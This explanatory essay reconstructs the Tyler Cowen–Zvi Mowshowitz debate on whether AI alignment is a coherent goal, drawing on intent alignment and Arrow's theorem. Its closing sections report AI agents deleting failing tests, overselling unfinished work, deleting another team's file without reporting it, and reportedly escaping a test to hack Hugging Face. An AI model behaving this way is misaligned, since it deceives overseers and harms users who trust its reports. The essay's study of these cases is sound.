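# Tyler Cowen and Zvi Mowshowitz on whether AI alignment is a coherent goal

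## The two writers and their exchanges since 2023

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University, where he also chairs the Mercatus Center, a research institute, according to his website. He and his colleague Alex Tabarrok write Marginal Revolution, a blog on economics and other subjects. In his book *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen argued for the immense importance of long-run economic growth, and Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this belief explains much of what Cowen says about artificial intelligence. Mowshowitz writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. He goes through AI news item by item in its numbered issues, and between them he publishes long replies to other writers, including Cowen.

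Cowen and Mowshowitz have argued in public mostly about questions other than whether "aligning" AI is a coherent goal, above all whether anyone can foresee where AI leads. The neat pairing of positions on alignment that people associate with them is a reconstruction. In that pairing, Cowen objects that people and institutions are not aligned with one another, so there is nothing definite for an AI to be aligned with, and Mowshowitz replies that this confuses getting an AI to do what anyone intends with settling conflicts between people.

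### What "alignment" means

An AI system is aligned, broadly, when its aims match those of some person, group or standard. The term is incomplete unless one specifies which. A chatbot might be aligned with the company that built it but not with its user, or the other way round.

Paul Christiano, who worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, proposed a narrower sense of alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this intent alignment in a December 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

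Christiano's definition requires only that A try to do what H wants. If A buys apples because it wrongly believes that H wants them, A is still aligned. Christiano treats moral and psychological mistakes the same way, so an aligned AI can misjudge people badly. He did not insist on the label "alignment", but he wanted some term to distinguish this problem from others, such as "understanding what humans want" or "solving philosophy".

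In 2025 the newsletter jasmi.news asked who H stands for, and answered that in practice it usually means the developers. Christiano's own examples are slightly inconsistent about this. On AXRP he defined an aligned AI as one that tries to do what "you" want, but his stereotypical failure was an AI that wants paperclips while "humanity" wants to flourish. The difference hardly matters for paperclips, since nobody wants a universe full of them, but it matters a great deal when H and H's neighbour want different things.

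### Cowen's essay of March 2023

On 27 March 2023 Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on his blog, and the online newspaper The Free Press reprinted it that spring. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Cowen (2023) began by writing that most Americans now alive have lived "outside of history", with their country dominant and no truly radical change in technology. He wrote that AI ends this period without radical technological change, and that American dominance is under strain. He thought hardly anyone was ready for this, and he saw nearly all the reactions he read, cheerful or gloomy, as ways of coping.

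Cowen's argument from uncertainty starts with earlier technologies. He argued that nobody at the beginning of the printing press had any real idea of what it would bring, and that the same was true of fire and fossil fuels. The press helped along the scientific revolution, but it also brought the writings of Lenin and Hitler and perhaps the wars of religion. Even so, he thought anyone replaying history would take it "in a heartbeat". If nobody can predict even the medium-run effects of such a technology, then every specific story about AI is improbable, including the one that ends in extinction. Cowen therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" and advised against answering the pessimists on their own terms.

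Cowen also argued that intelligent people can talk themselves into pessimism about the future. In his view, destroying is easier than creating, so it is easier to describe a future in which everything blows up than one in which things keep holding together. People who treat the future as a blank slate therefore become more pessimistic the longer they argue about it.

In the essay, Cowen also argued that we "should take the plunge" because we have no way to avoid AI. This argument would hold even if the forecasts of doom were credible. He imagined a reader asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing, and answered that staying on the ground was not an option. He thought that the period of calm was ending and AI was coming regardless, so the remaining question was whether "we at least get something for our trouble". He thought the gains could be immense,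 including help against other existential risks and some further years of American hegemony. He dismissed the prospect of international agreement, pointing to the state of the World Trade Organization and the United Nations and to the war in Ukraine.

Alignment comes up twice. Cowen wrote, right after recommending radical agnosticism, that he was "still for people doing constructive work on the problem of alignment", just as people work to improve other technologies. He added that he had funded some of this work through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. Further on, he asked whether America should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem.

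That phrase is the closest the essay comes to the objection now linked with Cowen. Read naturally, it implies that it matters whose purposes an AI serves, and that a Chinese success would not count as an American one. Cowen used this thought as a reason to hurry and did not conclude from it that alignment is incoherent.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz answered the same month, quoting the essay in full and responding between its paragraphs. He agreed with Cowen about nearly every past invention, and also about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, whose direct risks he called fully acceptable. He made an exception for AI that passes some threshold of capability. He argued that such a system is more than a tool, because it is stronger and faster than human intelligence and people can copy it. Somebody will give it an open-ended goal, he wrote, and taking control of the future is a good way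 to reach nearly any such goal.

At the end he sorted their differences into five:

1. Mowshowitz gave far more probability than Cowen to particular disaster scenarios, such as an AI that improves itself, seeks power and wins before people know there is a contest. He did not put this at 99 per cent, but he saw it as the natural default.
2. He also expected most of the *other* outcomes of sufficiently powerful AI to be bad by his values. This was what worried him most, and he regarded it as robust: it did not hang on any one chain of reasoning about how the catastrophe would go.
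3. He thought that people can make useful predictions beyond the short term. Cowen, as he understood him, thinks they cannot, and so falls back on economic growth as the one reliable guide.
4. He rejected the view that nobody can slow AI because China would press on regardless. He doubted that China could make real progress on its own, as opposed to imitating, and he was not convinced that coordination was hopeless.
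5. He did not accept that recent decades had been so calm. He had gone from rotary telephones to the internet, and then through Covid.

The argument from uncertainty is weakest on those other outcomes. If the future divides into a hundred scenarios, each with a 1 per cent chance, every one of them is "distant" in Cowen's sense. The chance of catastrophe is still 2 per cent if two of them are catastrophes and 80 per cent if eighty are, and not knowing which scenario will come true does not settle how many are bad. Cowen wrote as though doom were one narrow possibility among many, while Mowshowitz thought the good outcomes were narrow and hard to reach. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar complaint in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy, as he described it, is the step from "we have no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine". Alexander put the risk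 at 33 per cent and pointed out that Cowen had offered no number.

Cowen could reply, though he did not spell this out, that "most futures with powerful AI are bad" is itself a long-range forecast, the kind he distrusts. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether broad predictions can succeed where detailed ones fail. Mowshowitz said they can, and cited the myth of Prometheus, in which the Greek gods withheld fire because humans who had it would one day displace them. In every important sense, he argued, humans did. This is a poor example, since the Greeks told the story long after people had fire. His more general claim, that much more powerful things tend to take over from much less powerful ones, is harder to dismiss, and an economist might accept that sort of regularity in another setting.

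Mowshowitz's reply to the argument about options seems right. He supposed, for illustration, a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75 per cent chance if China builds it. Racing might then be the better choice, but the danger would still be 50 per cent, so the lack of an alternative doesn't show that building it is safe. He said that if he were told everyone must board some plane eventually, he would get to work on airplane safety.

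None of the five disagreements is about whether alignment is a coherent goal. Mowshowitz did not comment on Cowen's endorsement of alignment work, and he took the "more Chinese" remark as a claim about racing. When he raised alignment himself, he said that nobody yet had a solution. In March 2023 both men used the word for a real and unsolved problem.

### Later rounds

In May 2023 Cowen discussed AI risk with the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk. According to the episode summary that Cowen (2023) posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state. His demand for a more convincing case seems slightly at odds with the essay, because if nobody can foresee such futures, it is hard to see what a convincing case would look like.

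Their next exchange concerned one of Cowen's several interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz published his notes on it, *On Dwarkesh's 3rd Podcast With Tyler Cowen*, on 4 February 2024. He admired Cowen's thinking about the near future but lost patience with his views on the far future. Cowen expected AI systems to trade with one another in their own markets, perhaps with their own currencies, and Mowshowitz wanted to know what would happen to humans after that. He challenged Cowen with one of Cowen's own favourite instructions, "Solve for the equilibrium."

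The notes also help show where the two writers disagree. By Mowshowitz's account, Cowen said in the interview that existential risk is among the things people should be thinking about most, and that the only available safety would come from a dominant power that stays good. When asked what would change his position, he said it would change if international cooperation turned out to be very possible, or if no other country could make progress in AI. Neither condition has much to do with radical agnosticism. This suggests that the argument about options mattered more to Cowen's thinking than the argument from uncertainty, though the latter drew most of the criticism in 2023.

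Mowshowitz also complained that Cowen had misread him as saying that China, by regulating AI, had shown it would not compete. He explained that he had meant China was a bad reason for America to have no rules at all when China was restricting its own systems. Cowen's public response was generous and brief, and did not address the substance. In *Zvi Mowshowitz covers my podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*, he called the commentary "very long, very detailed, and very good" and reprinted only the paragraph in which Mowshowitz says that Cowen is misinterpreting people.

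Patel interviewed Cowen for a fourth time at the Progress Conference in 2024, and Mowshowitz published a commentary in January 2025. The dispute was about growth, and existential risk did not come up in the interview. Cowen expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth in real output. Mowshowitz found this far too low even on Cowen's own assumptions, and suggested calling the error the "Lump of Intelligence fallacy", after the old mistake of supposing that an economy holds only a fixed amount of work. The estimate also affects how one reads Cowen on risk. Someone who expects so modest an effect is picturing a much weaker technology than the one Mowshowitz fears, so the two can mean different things by "AI" without noticing.

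Early in 2025 both men wrote about the same paper on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people step by step rather than in a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, on Marginal Revolution, Cowen called the paper's argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but remained "very far from convinced". He asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" and expected cheap copies of leading models to keep AI decentralised, with many human owners. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz treated gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome unless something worse happens first, even if AI has been aligned "to a given user and developer". Both posts came close to the question of what alignment would achieve, which the 2023 exchanges had not.

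There is little direct evidence of exchanges between the two in 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI #153*, from early in the year, lists Cowen among the week's audio. In the spring, Mowshowitz mentioned Cowen's history of marginalism, the economic theory that gave Cowen's blog its name, in *AI #162* under the heading "Writing For The AIs". Cowen's position on the AI race had not changed. In his column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", published in The Free Press on 15 March, he argued that America's enemies will not slow AI development.

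But his tone about the worriers had sharpened. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, an August post that does not name Mowshowitz, Cowen (2026) told them to buy put options, contracts that pay out when share prices fall. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that this bet makes no sense for someone who expects AI to enrich the economy enormously and sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Cowen answered that most of the bad scenarios involve some visible catastrophe first, when the puts would pay out, and that spending five or ten thousand dollars a year would be enough. He took the fact that so few worriers do this as a sign that deep down they "realize" that "it really won't be that bad after all". By writing "realize", Cowen endorsed that forecast himself, which was fairly confident given that he had recommended radical agnosticism three years earlier.

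The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied on 10 September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026). He observed that people worried about AI safety believe first of all that AI will be transformative, and that this belief matters far more to an investor than their others. The tips he had received from them were mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. He conceded that it is "a little embarrassing" that their view looks so much like optimism to a trader. Cowen's test works best against someone who expects a slow, visible disaster while the stock exchange stays open. It works poorly against the scenario Mowshowitz described in 2023, in which the AI has won before anyone knows there is a fight, because the puts would never pay out.

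## Cowen's objection: people and institutions are not aligned with one another

Cowen's remarks on this subject are brief and scattered, and he usually made them while answering a question about something else. They are also milder than the view now linked with him, and he doesn't call alignment incoherent in any of them.

### What Cowen has said

After the March 2023 essay, Cowen returned to the subject in a column in the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper. He wrote it because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Cowen asked who was an expert in how AI systems will "interact with each other to create checks and balances", as decentralised human institutions do. He thought this called for social and political science as well as computer science. He also stated his starting assumptions, including that "decentralized social systems are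 fairly robust" and that national rivalries will always exist.

In their early-2024 interview, Patel asked Cowen whether it was dangerous that no single mind understands how large parts of the economy fit together. Cowen answered that this is inevitable under any system, and connected it with "some of the alignment debates". If one mind could understand or control everything, he said, "you have to worry a great deal about the corruptibility of that mind".

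Later in the interview, Patel complained that people who discuss alignment often imagine handing AI to the government and assume it will behave as they expect. Cowen shared the worry. He called himself pretty patriotic, but he cited the US government's long history of "killing, enslaving, doing other terrible things to people" and thought its lead in AI could make it worse. He would still prefer it to China or Russia. He also described relations between the federal government's branches and agencies as "a kind of anarchy".

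In early 2025 Cowen asked, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?", which is the most sweeping of these remarks. His May 2026 post, which the blog New Savanna reprinted in *Tyler Cowen on Robert Wright's The God Test* (2026), is weaker evidence. In it, he predicted that much of the coming debate about awe at AI would really be people "arguing over relative status, but under different guises".

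All this is a view about power and institutions. Getting from it to the claim that alignment is an ill-posed goal takes several more steps, and the argument below is a reconstruction:

1. Alignment is always alignment with someone or something.
2. People and institutions want incompatible things.
3. No neutral rule merges their wants into one target.
4. So "aligned AI" names no definite goal.
5. Societies manage conflict through markets, law and competition, without shared aims, and can manage AI in the same way.

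### Aligned with whom?

The opening premise is true, since "aligned" doesn't specify with whom or what, and writers answer that differently. In a New York Times interview, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described alignment with the aims of "the people building" the systems. The technology newsletter Reboot pointed out that, for now, the builders are private companies. In *Aligned with Whom?*, the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment, with whoever operates the system, from social alignment, with the wider group the system affects.

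But loyalty is a coherent concept even though a spy may be loyal to one government and disloyal to another. In the same way, "aligned" is meaningful once somebody names the principal, the person or body on whose behalf the AI is meant to act.

If there is anarchy inside the federal government, as Cowen remarked, naming a principal is harder than it looks. An AI whose principal is "the United States" still needs to know whether to follow the president, Congress or the courts when they disagree. Cowen made a similar point to Patel about the later Soviet Union. The Communist Party oversaw a formally planned economy, but managers pursued their own gain and set prices too low so that they could take bribes. An AI aligned with "the Soviet economy" would have had to choose between the plan and the managers.

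Still, naming an office, a written charter or a procedure, such as a majority vote in Congress, ends this regress by giving the AI something fairly definite to follow. People may hate the choice, but that is a different objection from saying the AI has nothing to follow.

### Do people want incompatible things?

People and institutions often want different things, but this is less of a problem than wanting incompatible things. A baker and a customer can trade because the baker would rather have the money and the customer would rather have the bread. Similarly, an AI can write a sonnet for one user and check another's tax return without having to reconcile what they want.

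People who want different things can't all get them when everyone has to live with one outcome. This is true of whether the most powerful models should be free for anyone to download, whether armies may use them to choose targets, and how much risk a country should take to stay ahead of its rivals. The premise is plainly correct on such questions, and these cases are enough for the reconstructed argument.

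### Merging many wants into one

Suppose three parties have to settle on one policy for very powerful AI. Under policy X, anyone may download the models. Under Y, a few licensed firms run them, and under Z, an international body does.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Y | Z | X |
| C | Z | X | Y |

They vote on the policies two at a time. X beats Y with the votes of A and C, Y beats Z with the votes of A and B, and Z beats X with the votes of B and C. The majority's preferences therefore go in a circle, even though each party's own ranking is consistent.

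The order of voting then decides the result. If X meets Y first, X wins and then loses to Z. If Y meets Z first, Y wins and then loses to X. The policy that enters last wins, so whoever sets the agenda can pick the winner even when everyone votes honestly.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem, in its standard form, concerns a finite group of at least two people and a set of at least three outcomes. Each person ranks all the outcomes, with ties allowed, and ranks them transitively: anyone who puts x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, puts x at least as high as z. A preference aggregation rule takes every possible combination of such rankings and returns a ranking of the same kind for the group. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all three of these conditions:

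- **Unanimity:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
- **No dictator:** there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Giving up a condition makes many rules possible. The Borda count, for instance, gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. In the example, all three policies get three points, and a three-way tie is a valid group ranking.

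The Borda count, however, violates independence. If party C changes its mind about Z and ranks the policies X, Z, Y, then X rises to four points while Y stays at three. This breaks the tie between X and Y, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Whether this makes the rule unfair is debatable. Arrow's theorem therefore supports the premise only if "neutral" includes independence, and many people would give up independence before the other two conditions.

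The theorem also covers only rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone feels or how one person's loss compares with another's gain. Cowen himself wants to use that information. In the Star Tribune column he complained that he did not hear "a more systematic cost-benefit analysis of AI progress", which would add up gains and losses across people. Anyone who asks for such an analysis has accepted that some rule can combine many people's interests well enough to guide policy, even if others dispute the weights.

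Cowen mentions Arrow's impossibility theorem in the interview with Patel but draws no conclusion about AI from it. Patel had compared the alignment problem to the question of whether the living should respect the wishes of earlier generations. Cowen replied that he had never met anyone with a consistent view of the wishes of the dead. Patel then described ancient Greek families who prayed to their ancestors as gods, until there were thousands whose names they had forgotten. Cowen joked that this was "like the Arrow Impossibility Theorem for all the gods".

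### Agreement on the worst outcome

Suppose we add a fourth outcome, D, in which everyone dies. All three parties rank it last. They still disagree about X, Y and Z, but each of these policies beats D by three votes to none. A Borda count over the four outcomes gives X, Y and Z six points each and D none. Any rule that respects unanimity must rank D below the rest, and unanimity is one of Arrow's conditions. So his theorem is a weak argument against the claim that people share at least the goal of avoiding D.

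A group can fail to agree on the best outcome and still rule some outcomes out. So even if no neutral rule can merge what its members want, it doesn't follow that "aligned AI" names no definite goal. "Do not kill everyone" is a minimal goal that doesn't settle disputes over copyright or who should own the data centres, but it is definite, because an AI either meets it or doesn't.

One sincere dissenter is enough to break strict unanimity, and there may well be dissenters about outcomes somewhat short of D. According to *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche*, a blog post of August 2026, many people would call it good for AI to take over from humans because they expect the machines to be smarter and "more moral". Most voting rules would still rank an outcome near the bottom if eight billion people hated it and a few thousand liked it. That guarantee is weaker than unanimity but probably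 enough for practical purposes.

Cowen's best answer is that in most real choices about AI, governments and firms choose between policies that each carry some risk, rather than between D and something tolerable. Two people who rank the outcomes identically can still disagree about which policy to choose. Suppose both prefer X to Z and Z to D, and adopting X brings a 10 per cent chance of D. Both score X at 100 and D at zero, so the gamble is worth 90 to each of them. If one scores Z at 20 and the other scores it at 95, the first will gamble and the second will refuse. Cowen came close to this reasoning when he told Patel that the pursuit of intelligence, with all the dangers it has brought, was "a gamble I would take".

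He also thinks D is unlikely. In the interview he put the risk of everyone dying as "quite low", and worried far more about a collapse into something like the medieval Balkans, with a much smaller population. He said this was probably the default, with or without AI. He thought the cause would be destruction becoming cheap, and asked what the world would look like if destroying a city with a nuclear weapon cost $50,000. In such a world the danger comes from people who want incompatible things and have the means to pursue them. Tools that obeyed their owners perfectly would not help much, and might make matters worse.

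Nearly everyone would also rank that collapse close to the bottom, yet Cowen thinks it quite likely. This seems to be the strongest point on his side, although he did not spell it out. Rival states can agree that a war would be terrible for all of them and arm anyway, because each fears being the only one that did not. Similarly, an AI developer can aim to avoid the outcome everyone ranks worst, but developers would still need a way to hold one another to that aim. *alignment is not all you need* instead supposes that people have solved alignment and even global coordination, and points out that whoever controls the systems would still control "the world's productive capacity".

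### Institutions in place of shared aims

The positive half of the argument draws heavily on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Patel asked Cowen how the market finds a general equilibrium, in which every market clears at once, when computer scientists have found that calculating one is intractable. Cowen answered that it doesn't. "It's just solving for something that gets us into the next day", he said, and he thought this was what kept a society going.

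Applied to AI, this would mean that nobody has to work out what humanity wants overall. People would need only rules that let systems with different owners and aims deal with one another without causing serious damage. Cowen made a similar point about the wishes of the dead. He expected "practical attempts to find something sustainable", which people would justify afterwards, rather than a strict philosophical answer. He also expects AI agents to develop their own system of property rights.

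A 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, "The economics of agents", gives a more concrete example. It quotes Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, who called companies "the original superintelligence". They already out-think their customers, for example by selling overpriced insurance at the end of a booking. Collison hoped that personal AI agents would make the contest more equal by comparing products more patiently than any human shopper. The comment below the quotation adds that sellers will try to use agents to collude, and that this may be hard to prevent by law. Prices may then rise for a while before dropping as the collusion breaks down or new sellers enter the market.

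Collison admitted that much of this depends on the agents being "on the consumer's side". If an agent secretly works for the seller, competition between agents doesn't help the customer, so this remedy needs at least some alignment between an AI and its principal.

The blog also linked to a small experiment in which an independent developer gave sixteen agents a market, 1,000 satoshis each (a tiny sum in bitcoin) and no instructions on how to use the money. After a hundred rounds, four had roughly doubled their money, two had nothing, and the richest three held more than half of the total. Some had learned to exploit trusting agents without being told to. One experiment with sixteen agents can't show much about an economy, but it suggests that an approach based on "markets, law and competition" would depend heavily on the law.

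Cowen's own examples also cast doubt on the words "without shared aims". He told Patel that Singapore's public hospitals succeed, as far as he can tell, because their managers "care about doing a good job" and enough of the staff follow their lead. He credited the quality of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, partly to civic virtue and partly to careers in which morality and self-interest coincide. Such institutions don't need everyone to want the same thing, but they do need key people to share roughly the institution's goals. If AI systems take over those people's jobs, somebody will have to make sure the systems have roughly those goals too.

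Cowen's support for checks and balances is also in tension with his reliance on a dominant power for safety. He wants the United States, Britain and some others to dominate AI, but nobody can check a dominant power. Cowen knows this, and called the hope that it stays good enough "a deeply fraught proposition". For Our Posterity's *response to tyler cowen on ai risk* criticised him for saying that nobody can predict AI risk, yet his confidence in decentralised systems is itself a forecast about AI.

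### Meaningless, underspecified or less important?

The strongest of the objection's three versions is that "aligned AI" means nothing. Jonathan Rowson (2026), in *AGI*, comes close to this when he calls it laughable to leave aligning AI to technology firms and doubts whether the idea "even made sense in the first place". Cowen's words do not support this version. He endorsed constructive work on alignment and paid for some of it, which would be odd if he thought the goal meaningless.

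A more modest claim is that alignment is underspecified until someone says whose aims count. Cowen's "more Chinese" remark and his worry about what his own government might do with AI both imply this. He has not developed the claim into an argument, but it is correct, and people can address it by simply saying whose aims they mean.

Cowen's words best support the claim that alignment matters less than institutions do. He told Patel that he differs from the pessimists in treating "a decentralized world and its principles" as primary, and that nobody can "wake up in the morning and legislate safety". In the Star Tribune column he wrote that the best way to create safety is to build and deal with problems along the way, "sometimes even in a hurried fashion". *AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* states the same priority more harshly, criticizing talk of alignment for letting people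 avoid "the hard political or economic or moral questions". Someone can hold this view and still think alignment is a coherent goal. The case for this view depends on how well institutions would cope with AI systems that aren't aligned with anyone, and neither the voting cycle nor Arrow's theorem helps answer that.

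## Mowshowitz's reply: obeying an intention and choosing whose intention are two problems

Collison's shopping agents would protect customers only if they worked for those customers. Mowshowitz has argued since 2023 that nobody knows how to make an AI work reliably for anyone, and the reply now linked with him is based on this argument. He distinguished most fully between making an AI obey an intention and choosing whose intention it obeys in a post called *types and degrees of alignment*. The post dates from about the middle of 2023, judging by a reader's comment that mentions OpenAI's "latest" paper, which came out at the end of May that year. Mowshowitz did not mention Cowen in the post, so treating it as an answer to him is a reconstruction.

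### Ten things "aligned" could mean

Mowshowitz listed ten things that people might want from an aligned AI. Four of them concern a single person. Suppose a man asks an AI to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon. If it does what he says, he may leave at four in the morning and change planes twice. If it does what he means, he gets a cheap flight with a bearable schedule. It could also do what he should have said, and notice that his meeting is in Porto. Or it could do what is best for him, and tell him to cancel the trip because he needs sleep. Four more items raise similar questions about society as a whole. The last two are the friendly mixture of everything that "a broadly good guy" would choose, and strict obedience to rules that somebody wrote long ago.

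He argued that no AI can do all ten at once, so its makers must pick at most one as the main target. Reaching the target is a separate problem, and whichever they pick, nobody knows how to do that for systems more intelligent than people, or even how to do it robustly for current ones.

He compared the machine to a man who cannot serve two masters. One commenter objected that people serve several masters all the time, including their families, communities and countries. That seems right but incomplete. A nurse answers to the patient, the hospital and the law, and mostly manages because she has some idea of which comes first when they conflict. Somebody would have to give an AI such an ordering too.

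Mowshowitz also conceded more than the usual contrast between the two men suggests, writing that many of the ten are "not actually logically coherent or consistent" even individually. He had similar doubts about what he called robust alignment, roughly an AI's reliably bringing about things people value even in situations far from its training. He therefore held that some versions of alignment make sense and remain unsolved, which is a weaker claim than that alignment in general is a coherent goal.

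In a podcast interview from around the same time, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, he complained that many people treat alignment as "some sort of weird Boolean", a value that is either true or false. They suppose that once somebody works out how to align one system, every system is aligned and everything is fine. He thought this made the problem look far easier than it is. He also repeated the point about open-ended goals from his March reply to Cowen, that an AI told to make the most money would seek power, so it could follow its instructions and still be dangerous. Similarly, in the post, getting an AI to do something a human selects is only one of four requirements, and another is that people keep choosing to stay in control.

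When Mowshowitz criticised Cowen by name in *AI #153*, he made a different complaint. He credited Cowen with insisting that very capable AI is coming, but thought Cowen hit "some sort of stop sign" and did not consider what follows. For example, Cowen expects the people who build and work with AI to gain money and influence, and Mowshowitz raised the possibility that the AIs will gain them instead. Cowen's forecast assumes that AIs will go on serving the people who use them, and Mowshowitz thinks nobody can yet guarantee that.

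### The reply in four steps

Put together as an answer to Cowen's objection, the argument runs:

1. Somebody has to choose whose intention an AI should follow, and people may disagree about the choice.
2. Making the AI follow the chosen intention is a separate task, which can fail even when nobody disagrees.
3. Nobody can yet do this reliably.
4. So disagreement between people does not show that the task is ill-posed, and ending the disagreement would not complete it.

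Cowen could accept the first step, since it is close to his own starting point. The argument depends mostly on the next two steps, which are easier to test using a table with an example in each cell.

| | The people involved agree | The people involved disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI does what is intended** | A programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and it fixes the bug. | A landlord's agent bargains skilfully for a rent increase that the tenant opposes. |
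| **The AI does not do what is intended** | A programmer asks for a program to be fixed so that it passes its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. | Two ministries fight over how an agent should share out water, and it follows neither plan. |

The landlord's agent works perfectly and the tenant is still worse off, so better engineering won't help the tenant. Cowen has this sort of conflict in mind. In the water dispute both problems occur, and each ministry may well blame the other for what the software did.

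The deleted tests are the important case for Mowshowitz. Tests are short checks that run a program on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Suppose a program fails three of its 40 tests and the agent deletes those three. The other 37 pass, so the programmer sees a report with no failures, but her program is as broken as before. There is one user, and nobody disputes what she wanted or whose wishes counted, so a vote or a treaty would not have helped her.

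But an agent that honestly tried to make the repair and lacked the skill would still count as aligned under Christiano's definition. A real case belongs in this cell only if there is some sign that the agent could have done otherwise.

### Does this happen?

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defined reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, and the deleted tests fit that definition. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, of which 45 involve tampering with tests. Nobody has verified these complaints, and they can't show how often agents tamper with tests, but they suggest that the example is not just hypothetical.

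Ryan Greenblatt gave a more detailed account in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. In his experience, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. On very hard tasks, agents working for long periods on their own quite commonly cheated, and their write-ups sometimes convinced the AIs he had assigned to review them. He wrote that he would call a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest".

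Greenblatt admitted that he could not always tell bad motives from lack of ability. But when he asked the model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. Since the information was available to it in some form, lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. He suspected that training had rewarded the appearance of success on work that is hard to grade, leaving the model with a jumble of habits that make its work look good. He did not infer that it had a secret plan.

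He pointed out that his use of the models was unusual, because he pushed them to their limits on work that is hard to check. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that these problems would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his, and about a 45 per cent chance that they would almost vanish. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work so hard to judge that experts often disagree about it.

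### What the Gray Swan figures measure

The security company Gray Swan made a broader comparison in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test put 20 models through 25 scenarios of ordinary work and measured how often each one cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 per cent (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

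The size of that gap supports Mowshowitz's second step. The gap presumably comes from how the companies built and trained the models. Disagreement between people can't explain it, because the models all faced the same scenarios, and nobody had to settle a dispute about values to get from 62.8 to 0.8. The best score also counts somewhat against his third step, at least for ordinary tasks, where a failure rate below one per cent is starting to look reliable.

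The averages can hide where a model cheats, though. A model could score 8 per cent by cheating every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, and its users would want to know which two. The scenarios also leave out most of what worried Greenblatt, since a company can only count cheating that it can recognise. A low score alone also can't show whether an agent never cheats or just behaves well when it detects a test.

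The benchmark does not isolate one person's intention either. According to Faisal, it counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should not. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The person who asked for the space presumably didn't want that, but a selfish person might not have minded. The test would count it as cheating either way, so this part of the score measures consideration for other people as well as obedience.

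The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states an obvious inference from these results. Gray Swan's scenarios do not establish it, but other evidence gives it some support. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI wanted to know how good its agents were at the test, and its staff did not need to resolve a conflict of values to see that this was the wrong way to pass it.

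### Are one person's intentions any clearer?

A critic can answer that the left-hand column of the table is empty, because even one person has conflicting intentions. *The self-unalignment problem* argues that alignment is a relation between a system and a human, and that the human is not "self-aligned". The programmer may want her program finished today and also want it done properly, and next week she may want a different program. Cowen's problem would then arise even when a system serves only one person.

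In *AI #153* Mowshowitz discussed an Anthropic study of conversations in which its model Claude risked leaving people with less accurate beliefs, or leading them to act against their own values. Users approved more than usual of the conversations where this risk was moderate or severe. An AI that aims at the user's approval would therefore behave differently from one that aims at the user's considered values, though someone could describe either as doing what the user wants.

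But people can clearly violate a vague intention. If two friends agree to meet "around noon", it is unclear whether a quarter past is late, but someone who turns up at midnight has broken the agreement. The programmer may not have decided between a quick patch and a tidy rewrite. She may even be glad to learn that the three tests were wrong and should be removed. In none of these cases does she want the agent to remove the tests and let her believe the program works. As in the unanimity reply to the voting cycle, her possible intentions favor different results, but all of them rule out this one.

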